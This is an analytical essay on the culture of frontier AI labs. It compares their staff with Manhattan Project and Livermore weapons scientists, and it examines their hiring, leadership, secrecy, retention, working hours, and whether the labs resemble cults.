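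Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany did not leave. Most often they cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their objections until peace came. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these people a minority with a social conscience. He wrote that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

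Rotblat could not question his colleagues freely when he left, so he relied on conversations from earlier and from much later. Someone who quit also has a motive to think other people had inadequate reasons for staying. But Rotblat didn't claim to be morally stronger than his colleagues, and wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if it happened again.

Rotblat's case suggests that one way to test whether the race argument is someone's real motive is to see what they do when the rival drops out. When Germany dropped out, the Manhattan Project continued, with Japan as the target and the Soviet Union as the next adversary. The rival in AI has also changed, from Google to China, though this doesn't prove bad faith, because Chinese labs are real competitors. But a researcher who would carry on whoever the rival was, or with no rival at all, is working for some other reason.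 Every AI lab still has rivals, so nobody at one has had to decide, as Rotblat did, whether to stay after the rival dropped out.

### How Livermore made weapons scientists

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson was campaigning for a nuclear weapons freeze in San Francisco when he debated a bomb designer at a high school. He was shocked to find that he liked the man, he told Dreifus in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (2002). In 1987 he moved to Livermore, California, home to one of America's two nuclear weapons design laboratories (MIT News, *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*). His book about the people there, *Nuclear Rites*, came out in 1996.

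Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could visit only the laboratory's cafeteria. He shared houses with employees for two years, attended their churches, joined their baseball and basketball teams and collected their life stories. In a talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, he said he had expected right-wing Republicans but met more liberals than conservatives, including some who had marched against the Vietnam War. A university professor told him that the gentler students went to the weapons labs and the cut-throat ones became professors. The scientists had taken their jobs mostly for the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the supercomputers, which are close to the reasons people give for joining an AI lab.

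Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that new designers served as apprentices until they had a nuclear test of their own. They competed for a few places on the test schedule, and those who won one could spend 18 months preparing. In the last weeks, some worked 80 hours a week and slept on cots in their offices. By the 1980s the tests were underground, so the designers saw only needles flickering in a control room. A crater usually appeared in the desert within hours. Many designers then felt let down, as people often do after finishing absorbing work.

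In Gusterson's account, the test was a rite of passage that bonded the team. The designers predicted what the bomb would do, and when the prediction came true, they felt that they controlled the weapon. According to *Inside the Bomb Factory*, a 1997 review of Gusterson's book in MIT Technology Review, this confidence extended to deterrence as a whole, the theory that nuclear weapons prevent war because nobody dares to start one.

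Secrecy strengthened the group further. Security checks reminded employees that they belonged to a select community, but also made them police themselves, for example by staying away from peace meetings. At the laboratory they always called a bomb a "device", and at home they could not talk about their work. One wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson.

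This training affected people's feelings as well as their opinions. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes nuclear weapons, Gusterson wrote that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements". When he asked the scientists whether they had nightmares about nuclear war, they said of course not. His own nightmares stopped after he had spent enough time among them.

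Gusterson also asked everyone whether they had thought about the ethics of the job. They repeatedly told him he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about it and their colleagues didn't. He concluded that many had considered the question privately but had nowhere at the laboratory to discuss it together. Some had reached definite positions. One man thought it more ethical to design nuclear weapons than napalm, because napalm burns people and nuclear weapons would only deter. McMaster University's *Writing Problems* reports that a designer Gusterson called Sylvia, whose aunt had suffered radiation sickness after Hiroshima, said she joined partly because she feared big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on. Some AI safety researchers give a similar reason for working at an AI lab.

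The people Gusterson interviewed may have exaggerated how much they had thought about ethics, since an anthropologist was asking. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, told him that most employees had needed a job and had never thought much about whether the work was moral. Leo Gao said much the same about his colleagues at OpenAI.

Gusterson's explanation of how the scientists lost their fear doesn't transfer easily to AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Roose that many employees arrived sceptical of the long-term dangers and became concerned when the models improved faster than they expected. Livermore's designers grew confident because their weapons behaved as predicted, whereas Amodei constantly worried that a model would "do something terrible that we didn't pick up on". AI lab employees also discuss the danger with each other and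 in public, which Livermore's scientists could not easily do.

### Lifton's darker account

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton studied survivors of Hiroshima and doctors who had worked at Auschwitz. In *The Nazi Doctors* (1986), he explained the doctors' behaviour by "doubling", in which a person forms a second self that can take part in killing while keeping their earlier, humane self. Lifton thought professionals might be especially capable of this, and gave the example of a physicist who loves his family and hates violence but develops a "nuclear-weapons self". Because the physicist knows he is a decent man, he can believe that the self who builds weapons is decent too. If Lifton is right, an AI lab that hires kind and conscientious people can rely less on their consciences than it might expect.

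Lifton also wrote about "nuclearism", the embrace of nuclear weapons as a solution to human problems. *The Genocidal Mentality*, his later book with the sociologist Eric Markusen, describes a "nuclear numbing" that makes nuclear war seem natural, and a belief among weapons professionals that people must make whatever they can. Kirkus Reviews called the book's analogy with Nazi medicine overblown. The doctors at Auschwitz killed people in front of them, whereas Livermore's scientists designed weapons they hoped nobody would use, and none of those weapons has been used in war.

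Lifton saw the scientists' certainty on this point as denial, while Gusterson was more willing to treat it as a reasoned belief. MIT Technology Review's critic thought he was too willing, and complained that he used academic theory to avoid saying whether the designers were right. But Lifton's idea of doubling is hard to test. A physicist who sleeps well seems to have doubled successfully, and one who sleeps badly shows that the humane self is still there, so it is hard to imagine a physicist who would count against the theory.

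Lifton's ideas are just as easy to apply to AI. Amodei told Roose that in safety research "the danger and the solution to the danger are coupled", which resembles nuclearism. But he had a technical reason for saying so, since a model needs to be good at language to detect when it is breaking its own rules. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said of the strain of running OpenAI that "you get used to anything". That could be numbing, but getting used to something can also be useful, as it is for surgeons, whose patients benefit when they get used to blood.

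### Eight kinds of moral disengagement

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, wanted to know how people with ordinary moral standards can do harm without condemning themselves. He called the process moral disengagement and described eight mechanisms. Each might match at least one statement from the AI industry, though some of the matches are poor.

Moral justification means presenting a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose. Amodei told Roose that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored their consciences would be building it, and "that wouldn't be good".

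Euphemistic labelling means giving something a milder name, such as "device" for a nuclear weapon at Livermore. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Srinivas Narayanan, then OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, used the company's phrase "iterative deployment" to mean researching and learning before fully releasing a product. The phrase sounds gentler than releasing something whose effects nobody fully knows. It also describes a real precaution, because OpenAI had first given its video generator, Sora, to a small group that included testers looking for harms.

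Advantageous comparison means comparing the act with something worse. Amodei said that if Anthropic never shipped anything, the models people used wouldn't be the safe ones. An engineer at Los Alamos reasoned similarly in a 1990 book excerpted in Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*. She said the Russians and Chinese were going "full tilt" and lacked her Christian ethics.

People displace responsibility when they blame whoever gave the order. Hinton's "somebody else would have" and Altman's "technology happens because it is possible" are looser examples, because both men blamed circumstances rather than a superior. Nobody orders a private lab to build AI, so its staff can blame only the race to build it.

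Diffusion of responsibility spreads blame over so many people that nobody feels much of it. Steven Adler's remark about cogs in a machine comes close to describing this. According to Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, Altman called the invention of AI "a collective effort" when an interviewer brought up Oppenheimer, but he seems to have been sharing credit rather than blame.

Someone who disregards or distorts the consequences avoids thinking about the harm or plays it down. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The joke makes light of the harm but hardly conceals it. Many people at the labs instead emphasize the danger. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Evan Hubinger, who wrote,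 "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

Dehumanisation makes the people at risk seem less than fully human. Altman told The New Yorker that people learn only two bits a second and must seem to a machine like "slowed-down whale songs". He was imagining the machine's point of view, so this is a weak example of dehumanisation.

Attribution of blame means holding the victims responsible. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. The company argued in court that his "misuse" of the product had contributed to his death. Defendants routinely make such arguments, so this one is better evidence of OpenAI's legal strategy than of what its engineers believe.

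### When a reason sounds like an excuse

Bandura's theory explains how people live with doing wrong, so anyone who applies it to Amodei's arguments has already assumed that Anthropic does wrong. If the company's safety work prevents more harm than its models cause, "a less careful company would do it otherwise" is a good reason to work there. If not, it might be a rationalisation or an honest mistake. A psychological diagnosis can't show whether the race argument is sound, because that depends on facts about rivals and risks.

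An employee's use of the race argument is also weak evidence of their motives. Suppose that nine in ten employees who have honestly weighed the argument would repeat it to a journalist, and so would nine in ten of those who use it to quiet their consciences. Hearing it would then not help the journalist tell which kind of employee is speaking.

Behaviour is more informative when people motivated by the race argument would act differently from people using it as a rationalisation. Rotblat believed his own version of the argument, and he left the Manhattan Project when it stopped being true. An AI researcher can offer a similar test by stating in advance what would make her quit, though outsiders will learn most if it happens and she has to choose. Yoshua Bengio's admission that he had believed what he needed to believe is better evidence of rationalisation than a stranger's diagnosis, but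 it concerns only him.

People can also rationalise with a belief that happens to be true. An engineer might be determined to believe her competitors are reckless whatever the evidence, and they might really be reckless. According to *At Peace With The Bomb*, an insider's account, weapons scientists liked to say that they worked on nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. There has been no nuclear war since 1945, which could mean the scientists were right or could be luck.

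### Where the comparison fails

A Mint columnist points out that the American government started the Manhattan Project, supervised it and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas private companies began the race to build AI. Scientists at Los Alamos could tell themselves that the president would decide what to do with the bomb. The leaders of an AI lab choose what to build, when to release it and whom to sell it to, so they bear more of the responsibility.

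Private ownership also gives AI developers more power than the nuclear scientists had. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, imagines that a private company tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. The company offers President Truman a bomb with a switch that disarms it near cities, but keeps its own arsenal without that restriction. Torenberg was attacking Anthropic for limiting the government's use of its models, and argued that anyone who objects to the government having such a weapon must explain why somebody else deserves it more.

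AI builders also have no world war to justify their hurry. Rotblat thought moral concepts "get thrown overboard" once fighting starts, and many of his colleagues expected the bomb to save soldiers' lives within months. AI labs face mostly commercial pressures. If a lab stopped, its employees would leave for competitors, its valuation would collapse and its investors would sue, according to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*.

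The weapons laboratories paid well by the standards of science and offered generous pensions, but Livermore's employees didn't own shares in the hydrogen bomb they worked on. Anthropic's employees hold fortunes in its shares, which is a motive missing from Rotblat's list. Drake Thomas, who works on safety there, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, but he can't prove it because nobody can offer him that trade.

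Nuclear weapons designers at Livermore could believe that their weapons would serve only as a deterrent and never be used. AI companies sell their products to the public, so their employees see people use them every day, sometimes to great benefit and sometimes to do harm. An engineer at one of these companies can't justify the work as deterrence, but can point to a patient whom a model has helped.

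The bomb was meant to destroy cities, while the catastrophe AI builders fear most is an accident. The closest parallel in the Manhattan Project was a worry that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. A few scientists took this seriously, and Oppenheimer had colleagues check the calculations before he went ahead. They understood the physics well enough to reach an answer. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a superintelligence, so Hubinger and Geoffrey Irving can give very different odds of extinction, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

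## How do the companies turn a mission into a shared culture?

Livermore spent decades turning physicists into weapons designers. Most people at OpenAI and Anthropic have worked there for less than three years, so these companies depend more on who they hire and what their leaders tell staff.

Outsiders know most about Anthropic, partly because of Nitasha Tiku's November 2026 investigation in The Washington Post. Tiku talked to over a dozen people who knew the company's culture well, including current and former employees. In the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), she wrote that Dario Amodei's essays, memos and talks had established beliefs that people inside the company treat as "obvious, urgent and righteous": that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development,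 and that Claude might be conscious. Tiku wrote that a belief that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world is at the core of the culture.

Not everyone there holds all these beliefs. Joe Carlsmith has argued that governments and companies could agree to hold off on superintelligence. Tiku's sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, so outsiders can't judge how typical they were. Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese account of the investigation, reported that Anthropic declined to comment. A few days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

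### Who gets in

Every candidate for a job at Anthropic, even in the back office, has a "culture interview". A former recruiter says in a Japanese digest on HeadTopics that the interviewer can come from any department and that a low mark often ends the application.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced. They also asked one applicant how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Two former employees told Mills that interviewers didn't always ask this question, though anonymous posts suggest they were asking it by 2025. Amodei has wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, which might explain the question.

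Tiku's reporting makes the interview sound like a loyalty test. One applicant had to read Dario Amodei's essays beforehand, and a hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that it was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gives a nearly opposite account. She says interviewers ask candidates to describe a slightly unusual belief and how they stood by it when that was uncomfortable, and that no particular belief is the right answer. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* likewise reports that the company expects candidates to think critically about Anthropic. Both accounts could be accurate, because a candidate can accept Anthropic's mission and still criticise how the company pursues it.

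The interview may not be good at detecting sincerity, since applicants can find out what they will be asked. Some pay current OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who work anonymously, an average of $4,600 for coaching. Suppose that 40 of 100 applicants would truly accept worthless shares for the sake of safety, and that 36 of them pass. If 15 of the other 60 can fake a good answer, 71% of those who pass are sincere. If coaching raises the number who can fake it to 45, the figure falls to 44%, barely above the 40% among all applicants.

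Google DeepMind built itself around scientists and recruited heavily from doctoral programmes. Demis Hassabis wanted to combine the freedom of a university with the focus of a start-up. Early on, he summarised the mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), draws on long conversations with him and presents him as wanting AGI above all to understand nature. That aim appeals to physicists and biologists who have never worried about human extinction.

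At xAI, Elon Musk puts engineering first. In July 2025 he abolished the job title "researcher" and said the company had only engineers. Meta has plenty of money, but its generative AI group seems to have lacked a shared purpose. Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who was leaving the group that summer, wrote to colleagues that it was hard to find anyone who believed in its mission, and that most people didn't know what it was. He was describing the group that existed before Mark Zuckerberg set up his expensive new superintelligence team, which may be different.

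### What leaders tell their staff

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he spends a third, maybe 40%, of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Twice a month he opens a long document in front of the whole company and talks about AI, politics and war. Staff call these sessions "Dario Vision Quests", a name he said he had resisted because it made him sound as if he were taking peyote. He said he talks this way so that staff will trust him to tell them the truth, including about what is going wrong.

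He also posts long memos on Slack, and staff receive bound copies of his 14,000-word essay on the promise of AI, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal profile. *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), 凤凰网's translation of an article in The Information, reports that Anthropic's economists have modeled what the "singularity" would do to American output and unemployment because he asked them to. In the same article, an investor calls him more of a religious leader than a chief executive, and others complain that he doesn't listen even to experienced people in the industry.

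Some employees found the leaders much easier to argue with. Ivan Vendrov had a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, when about 40 people worked in its office. He remembers the leaders as very responsive to criticism, but he thought the company was not doing what mattered, and he could never win that argument. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he recalls deciding that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. A company can therefore welcome dissent and still end up with very little of it. If the leaders have spent ten years preparing their case, a new employee with a vague but correct objection will usually lose the argument, and may conclude that the objection was wrong.

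OpenAI gives its staff less central direction. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there for about a year, described working this way in his essay *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025). When he arrived, he asked about the next quarter's roadmap and learned there wasn't one. People with a good idea started working on it, and often found someone else had done the same. Three or four prototypes of a coding tool were circulating before OpenAI settled on Codex, which French-Owen's team built and launched in seven weeks. Senior executives regularly joined discussions on Slack.

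OpenAI's staff also followed social media closely, and if a post about the company went viral on Twitter, someone inside would probably read it and consider it. French-Owen found more safety work than he had expected, but most of it dealt with practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, and less with an intelligence explosion. He left without a grievance and was proud of what he had built, so his account may be more favorable than most.

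The journalist Karen Hao found a more ideological company. She spent three days at OpenAI's office in 2019 and later interviewed more than 90 of its current and former staff for her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She describes the belief in AGI there as close to religious. In her analysis, the mission of benefiting humanity attracts talent and money, and is vague enough that leaders can reinterpret it whenever their plans change.

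Hao and French-Owen partly saw OpenAI at different stages. Many of her sources had joined a research nonprofit, while he arrived 18 months after ChatGPT's release, when the company already had a huge number of users. His essay also supports her point that the mission was vague, since it could justify both a cautious research institute and a coding product built in seven weeks.

### Nicknames, bonfires and a common enemy

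Anthropic's employees call themselves "Ants". Daniela Amodei's unofficial slogan is "Keep Anthropic weird", and her brother once came to a meeting of developers with a loaf of bread on his head. OpenAI's rituals were more solemn. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI" at the company's 2022 holiday party. Staff turned the phrase into a Slack emoji. For a leadership retreat, Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy of an AI that did not share human aims, and set it on fire.

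Staff often joke about these customs but may still be influenced by them. The sociologist Gideon Kunda spent a year at an American technology company in the 1980s for his book *Engineering Culture* (1992). Managers there built a culture of slogans, talks and workshops so that engineers would push themselves without close supervision. The engineers mocked it but still worked extremely hard, and managers could treat the mockery as proof of how open the company was. An Anthropic employee who laughs about a Vision Quest may likewise agree with most of what Amodei says in it.

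Distrust of competitors also holds people together. According to Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, Amodei has compared the legal fight between Sam Altman and Elon Musk to the one between Hitler and Stalin in remarks to colleagues, and likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. The article adds that people inside Anthropic call its brand strategy the "healthy alternative". Staff have noticed how much Amodei dwells on Altman, his former boss, and some joke that he has "Sama derangement syndrome", after Altman's username.

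Sukheja reports in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that when candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei says rivals then become much more interested in the practice. The request could also affect the recruits, since people often become more attached to a choice after explaining it to others.

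Shaya Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust of its rivals has distorted its judgement. He joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit about two years later. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he credits the company with selecting altruistic people and Amodei with immense care for the world. But he argues that Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying that others can't be trusted to lead. If it came to think better of OpenAI, its own acceleration would be harder to defend, so it has a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI.

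The same applies to individuals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work might do harm, and a low opinion of competitors helps them avoid the thought. Zarkesh used to call the culture a "hive mind", according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which relayed a Business Insider article about his letter. He didn't recognise how much of his reasoning was motivated until he had left and talked to hundreds of people elsewhere. Those people have biases too, and he may have absorbed theirs, as he had absorbed his colleagues'. But so few people leave the company that few have seen it from both inside and outside.

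### What staff can't talk about

Livermore's security rules made its designers feel like a select community. AI labs keep commercial secrets rather than state secrets, but some have taken on a similar atmosphere. In Vendrov's time, an FBI agent told employees at an all-staff meeting that several foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them.

Amodei was secretive long before he had his own company. At OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. He also made much of his team's code and many of its Slack channels private while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research. His former colleague Geoffrey Irving told Tiku that Amodei worried the research ideas could be dangerous in the wrong hands.

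At Anthropic, someone leaked Amodei's views on taking money from the Middle East. The company investigated and fired the person it identified as the source, a former employee told Tiku. Most large companies would fire someone for leaking, but this leak revealed an ethical choice by the leadership rather than the design of a dangerous model, so the secrecy protected Amodei as well as the public.

OpenAI keeps separate Slack workspaces with different permissions, and French-Owen couldn't tell friends in any detail what he was working on. He regularly read company news in the press before the company announced it to staff. Google DeepMind used to publish like a university department, and some scientists joined partly so they could publish. In April 2025, seven current and former researchers told the Financial Times that the lab had tightened its review of papers and could hold back strategically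 valuable work on generative AI for six months.

Secrecy affects a culture even if nobody intends it to. When employees can discuss their most interesting problems only with each other, they mostly hear their colleagues' opinions about them. Zarkesh advised people still at Anthropic to talk to the rest of the industry.

### What earns respect

Shares tie people to a lab, but colleagues' approval matters too, and people earn it for different things at each lab. OpenAI once wrote its ideals into its pay scale. Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that its career ladder required staff at one level to understand and internalise the company's charter. More senior staff had to make sure their teammates' projects complied with it, and those at a still higher level had to hold others accountable. By French-Owen's time, people rose mainly by having good ideas and being able to carry them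 out. Speaking well at company meetings or playing politics helped less than at other firms he knew.

Anthropic doesn't negotiate over pay, and its early staff frowned on luxury. Vendrov recalls that when the company surprised employees with a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack the next day that it set the wrong tone and that he would prefer rice and beans. Vendrov also remembers a recruiter asking if he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. He couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer, and said yes. A pledge made under this kind of pressure is weaker evidence of generosity than a voluntary one.

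Some of this restraint has survived the stock market listing. In El País' *Millonarios, austeros y adictos al trabajo*, the owner of a San Francisco restaurant says AI workers, including Anthropic's, book its private wine room several times a week and drink only water. They pay the $2,000 minimum without eating or drinking enough to reach it. A wealth manager in the city says Anthropic's staff talk about houses, furniture and helping relatives, whereas he remembers young Facebook engineers arriving in sports cars after Facebook listed in 2012. Anthropic's listing was only weeks old, though, and most employees could sell no more than a tenth of their shares.

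### What growth does to a culture

A company's size limits how much its leaders can shape it. OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in French-Owen's year there, so at least two-thirds of his colleagues at the end had joined after him. He wrote that almost everything breaks at that speed, including how people communicate, whom they report to and how they release products. Many engineers came from Meta, and OpenAI's emphasis on moving quickly reminded him of Meta's early days. Leo Gao saw something similar when recruits arrived from Google and Amazon.

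A lunch conversation that Vendrov overheard at Anthropic suggests that the consensus was already incomplete in 2022. Someone remarked that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. One of Vendrov's teammates said that some people just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and they changed the subject. Anthropic now has 5,300 employees, so many more people there probably agree with the teammate. Irving, an outside observer, told Tiku that Anthropic was gradually becoming like the other AI companies.

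Anthropic disputes that growth has weakened its culture. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company credits that culture for a "regrettable attrition" rate of 1% over the 12 months to September 2026. The rate counts only people the company was sorry to lose, and anyone who left that year had to give up shares that were about to become extremely valuable.

An earlier analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire is more useful because it compares the labs. It found in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. DeepMind's figure is almost as high as Anthropic's, but DeepMind also used contracts to keep people. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain were barred from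 joining a competitor for up to a year, with pay. At xAI, half of the 12 founders had left by February 2026, less than three years after the company began.

### DeepSeek and the other Chinese labs

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, described the company's culture in two interviews with the Chinese business publication Waves in 2023 and 2024. He said the goal was AGI, and that it might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. He said he was pursuing it mainly out of curiosity. He also wanted Chinese companies to contribute original research rather than rely on other people's.

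Liang hired mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities, doctoral students on internships and people a few years into their careers, and valued passion and curiosity more than experience. A study by Stanford's Hoover Institution partly supports this, finding that more than half of DeepSeek's paper authors had never studied or worked outside China. Liang said that nobody assigned tasks from above at the start of a project, and that anyone with an idea could use the company's chips without approval. One of DeepSeek's best-known inventions, a way of reducing the memory that language models need, began as a young researcher's personal interest. In this respect DeepSeek sounds more like the OpenAI that French-Owen described than like Anthropic.

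DeepSeek also gives away its models and explains how they work. Liang called this a cultural act more than a commercial one, because it earns engineers respect and helps attract talent. DeepSeek is open about its research, but The Information reported in March 2025 that the company had restricted some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports.

The founders of the other Chinese labs also talk about AGI. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called it the thing worth working on over the next decade or two, and took the company's Chinese name from Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*. Zhipu, which began at Tsinghua University, says it wants machines to think like humans. These statements show what founders want investors and recruits to hear. There is much less evidence about their employees. The Chinese professor interviewed by Field and colleagues thought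 the country's AI companies mainly wanted applications and profits.

DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and said technology companies should warn the public. Researchers in San Francisco say something close to this in private. But DeepSeek does not seem to claim publicly that humanity needs this particular company to be the first to build such AI.

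### Is any of this a cult?

Anthropic's hiring manager probably meant the word "cult" as a joke. Peter Thiel, an early backer of DeepMind, has used it almost as advice. He wrote in *Zero to One* (2014) that the best start-ups resemble slightly less extreme cults. The main difference, he wrote, is that cults tend to be fanatically wrong about something important.

Many sociologists avoid the word "cult" because people mostly apply it to groups they dislike. Janja Lalich, who spent ten years in a radical political group before she became a sociologist, still finds it useful. In *Bounded Choice* (2004), she looks for a charismatic leader, a belief system that promises to transform the world, rules that control members' behaviour, and social pressure to conform. Robert Jay Lifton studied Chinese "thought reform" and drew attention to control over what people can hear, a private vocabulary that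 shuts down argument, and a doctrine that nobody may question.

Sorting the evidence by these features gives a mixed picture:

| Feature | Frontier labs | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| World-changing mission | Strong at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind; weak in Meta's older AI group | Common, but rarely about human survival |
| Leader who supplies the beliefs | Strongest at Anthropic | Common under founders |
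| Private vocabulary and rituals | Present | Common |
| Control of life outside work | Little evidence, except travel limits at DeepSeek | Rare |
| Penalties for leaving | Lost shares; some legal restrictions | Common |
| Suppression of doubt | Open argument inside; punishment for leaks | Varies widely |

The clearest difference from cults is in control over members' lives. Cults often decide where people live, whom they marry and whether they can see their parents. More than half of Anthropic's founding team lived at some point in one group house in San Francisco, and Daniela Amodei still lives there with her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who also works at the company. But they chose to live together, and nobody has reported that Anthropic tells its thousands of employees how to live. DeepSeek's travel limits do restrict private life, but they are more likely meant to protect technology that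 matters to the Chinese state than to keep believers away from outsiders.

Leaving a lab can be expensive. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff in its exit documents with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the threat after the news site Vox exposed it, and Altman apologised. Other companies also use non-disparagement agreements, but threatening to take away earned shares is unusually harsh.

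People who leave a cult often lose their friends and family, but former lab employees mostly find well-paid work nearby, often at a competitor. Two months after denouncing Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wondered aloud about returning. Still, somebody who believes that human survival depends on their employer may feel that resigning is desertion. A share scheme can't produce that feeling, and most companies have no way to create it.

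Doubt is harder to judge, because the labs allow dissent but still show some of the conformity found in cults. Evan Hubinger wrote publicly that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and he kept his job. A group that suppressed doubt in the way Lifton described would not permit that. But Vendrov suppressed his doubts though no one ordered him to, and people who met Anthropic's staff told Tiku that the staff often repeated Amodei's positions. Hiring may explain much of this, since people who have read the same essays and accept their premises will sound alike on their first day, before any indoctrination.

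The computer engineers Kunda studied also had slogans, in-jokes and leaders who wanted their emotional commitment as well as their time. Meyer's *Mission as Management* recommends that companies outside AI learn from Anthropic's culture. But ordinary companies have an outside check that the labs partly lack. If a computer maker's staff deceive themselves about their product, customers stop buying it. Customers can tell Anthropic whether Claude writes good code, but not whether building it made the world safer.

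## What is it like to do this work?

Someone who believes their employer's work could decide humanity's future can always find a reason to stay late. Olsen and Bobrowsky reported in the Wall Street Journal (*AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results*, 2025) that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. A person who works 100 hours a week and sleeps seven hours a night has less than three hours a day for everything else.

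"Everyone is working all the time," said Madhavi Sewak, a distinguished researcher at Google DeepMind, who saw no natural stopping point. She was pleased that researchers were finally earning so much, but said nobody took holidays or had time for friends, hobbies or the "people they love".

The work is also hard to schedule. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, said you often don't know what training will produce until it finishes, or exactly how a model will behave until people are using it. Some companies appoint "captains" who watch a model's outputs closely for short periods. Sewak added that researchers know they are competing against time and don't want to leave good ideas unexplored, so they work on these ideas whenever they are free.

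Many people who build frontier AI enjoy the work. Batson called his subject "the most interesting scientific question in the world right now". He no longer had time for social media, and the closest he came was reading colleagues' theories and experiments on Slack. Calvin French-Owen was proud of helping to launch Codex at OpenAI, though he wrote that he had not worked so hard in nearly a decade. He stayed at the office until 11 or midnight most nights, woke with a newborn at 5:30 and was back at seven.

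Other reporting describes similar working hours. In summer 2025, Wired reported that many OpenAI employees were working 80 hours a week and that the company was largely shutting down for a week so they could recharge. An OpenAI leader warned them that Meta would use the break to pressure them into accepting job offers. A year later, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC that major pushes could last weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). A former OpenAI employee had worked at least 70 hours most weeks there and now worked 50 to 60 at a start-up.

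The Journal's interviewees repeatedly said they worked these hours by choice, though many felt worn down. Some people in the field have little choice. The former OpenAI employee described "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told staff working on its Gemini models in early 2025 that 60 hours a week was the sweet spot for productivity. Meta moved people onto AI teams with so little warning that they called it being "drafted", and a former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit.

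These extreme hours are probably not typical even at the labs. Olsen and Bobrowsky found them mainly in small teams that improve the core models or turn new abilities into products, and these teams often worked on after lower-paid colleagues had gone home. Almost all the figures are also people's own estimates. In 2011, John Robinson and colleagues compared such estimates with time diaries and found that Americans who claimed to work more than 75 hours a week overstated their hours by about 25 on average. If lab staff overstate theirs by as much, a reported 80-hour week is really about 55 hours.

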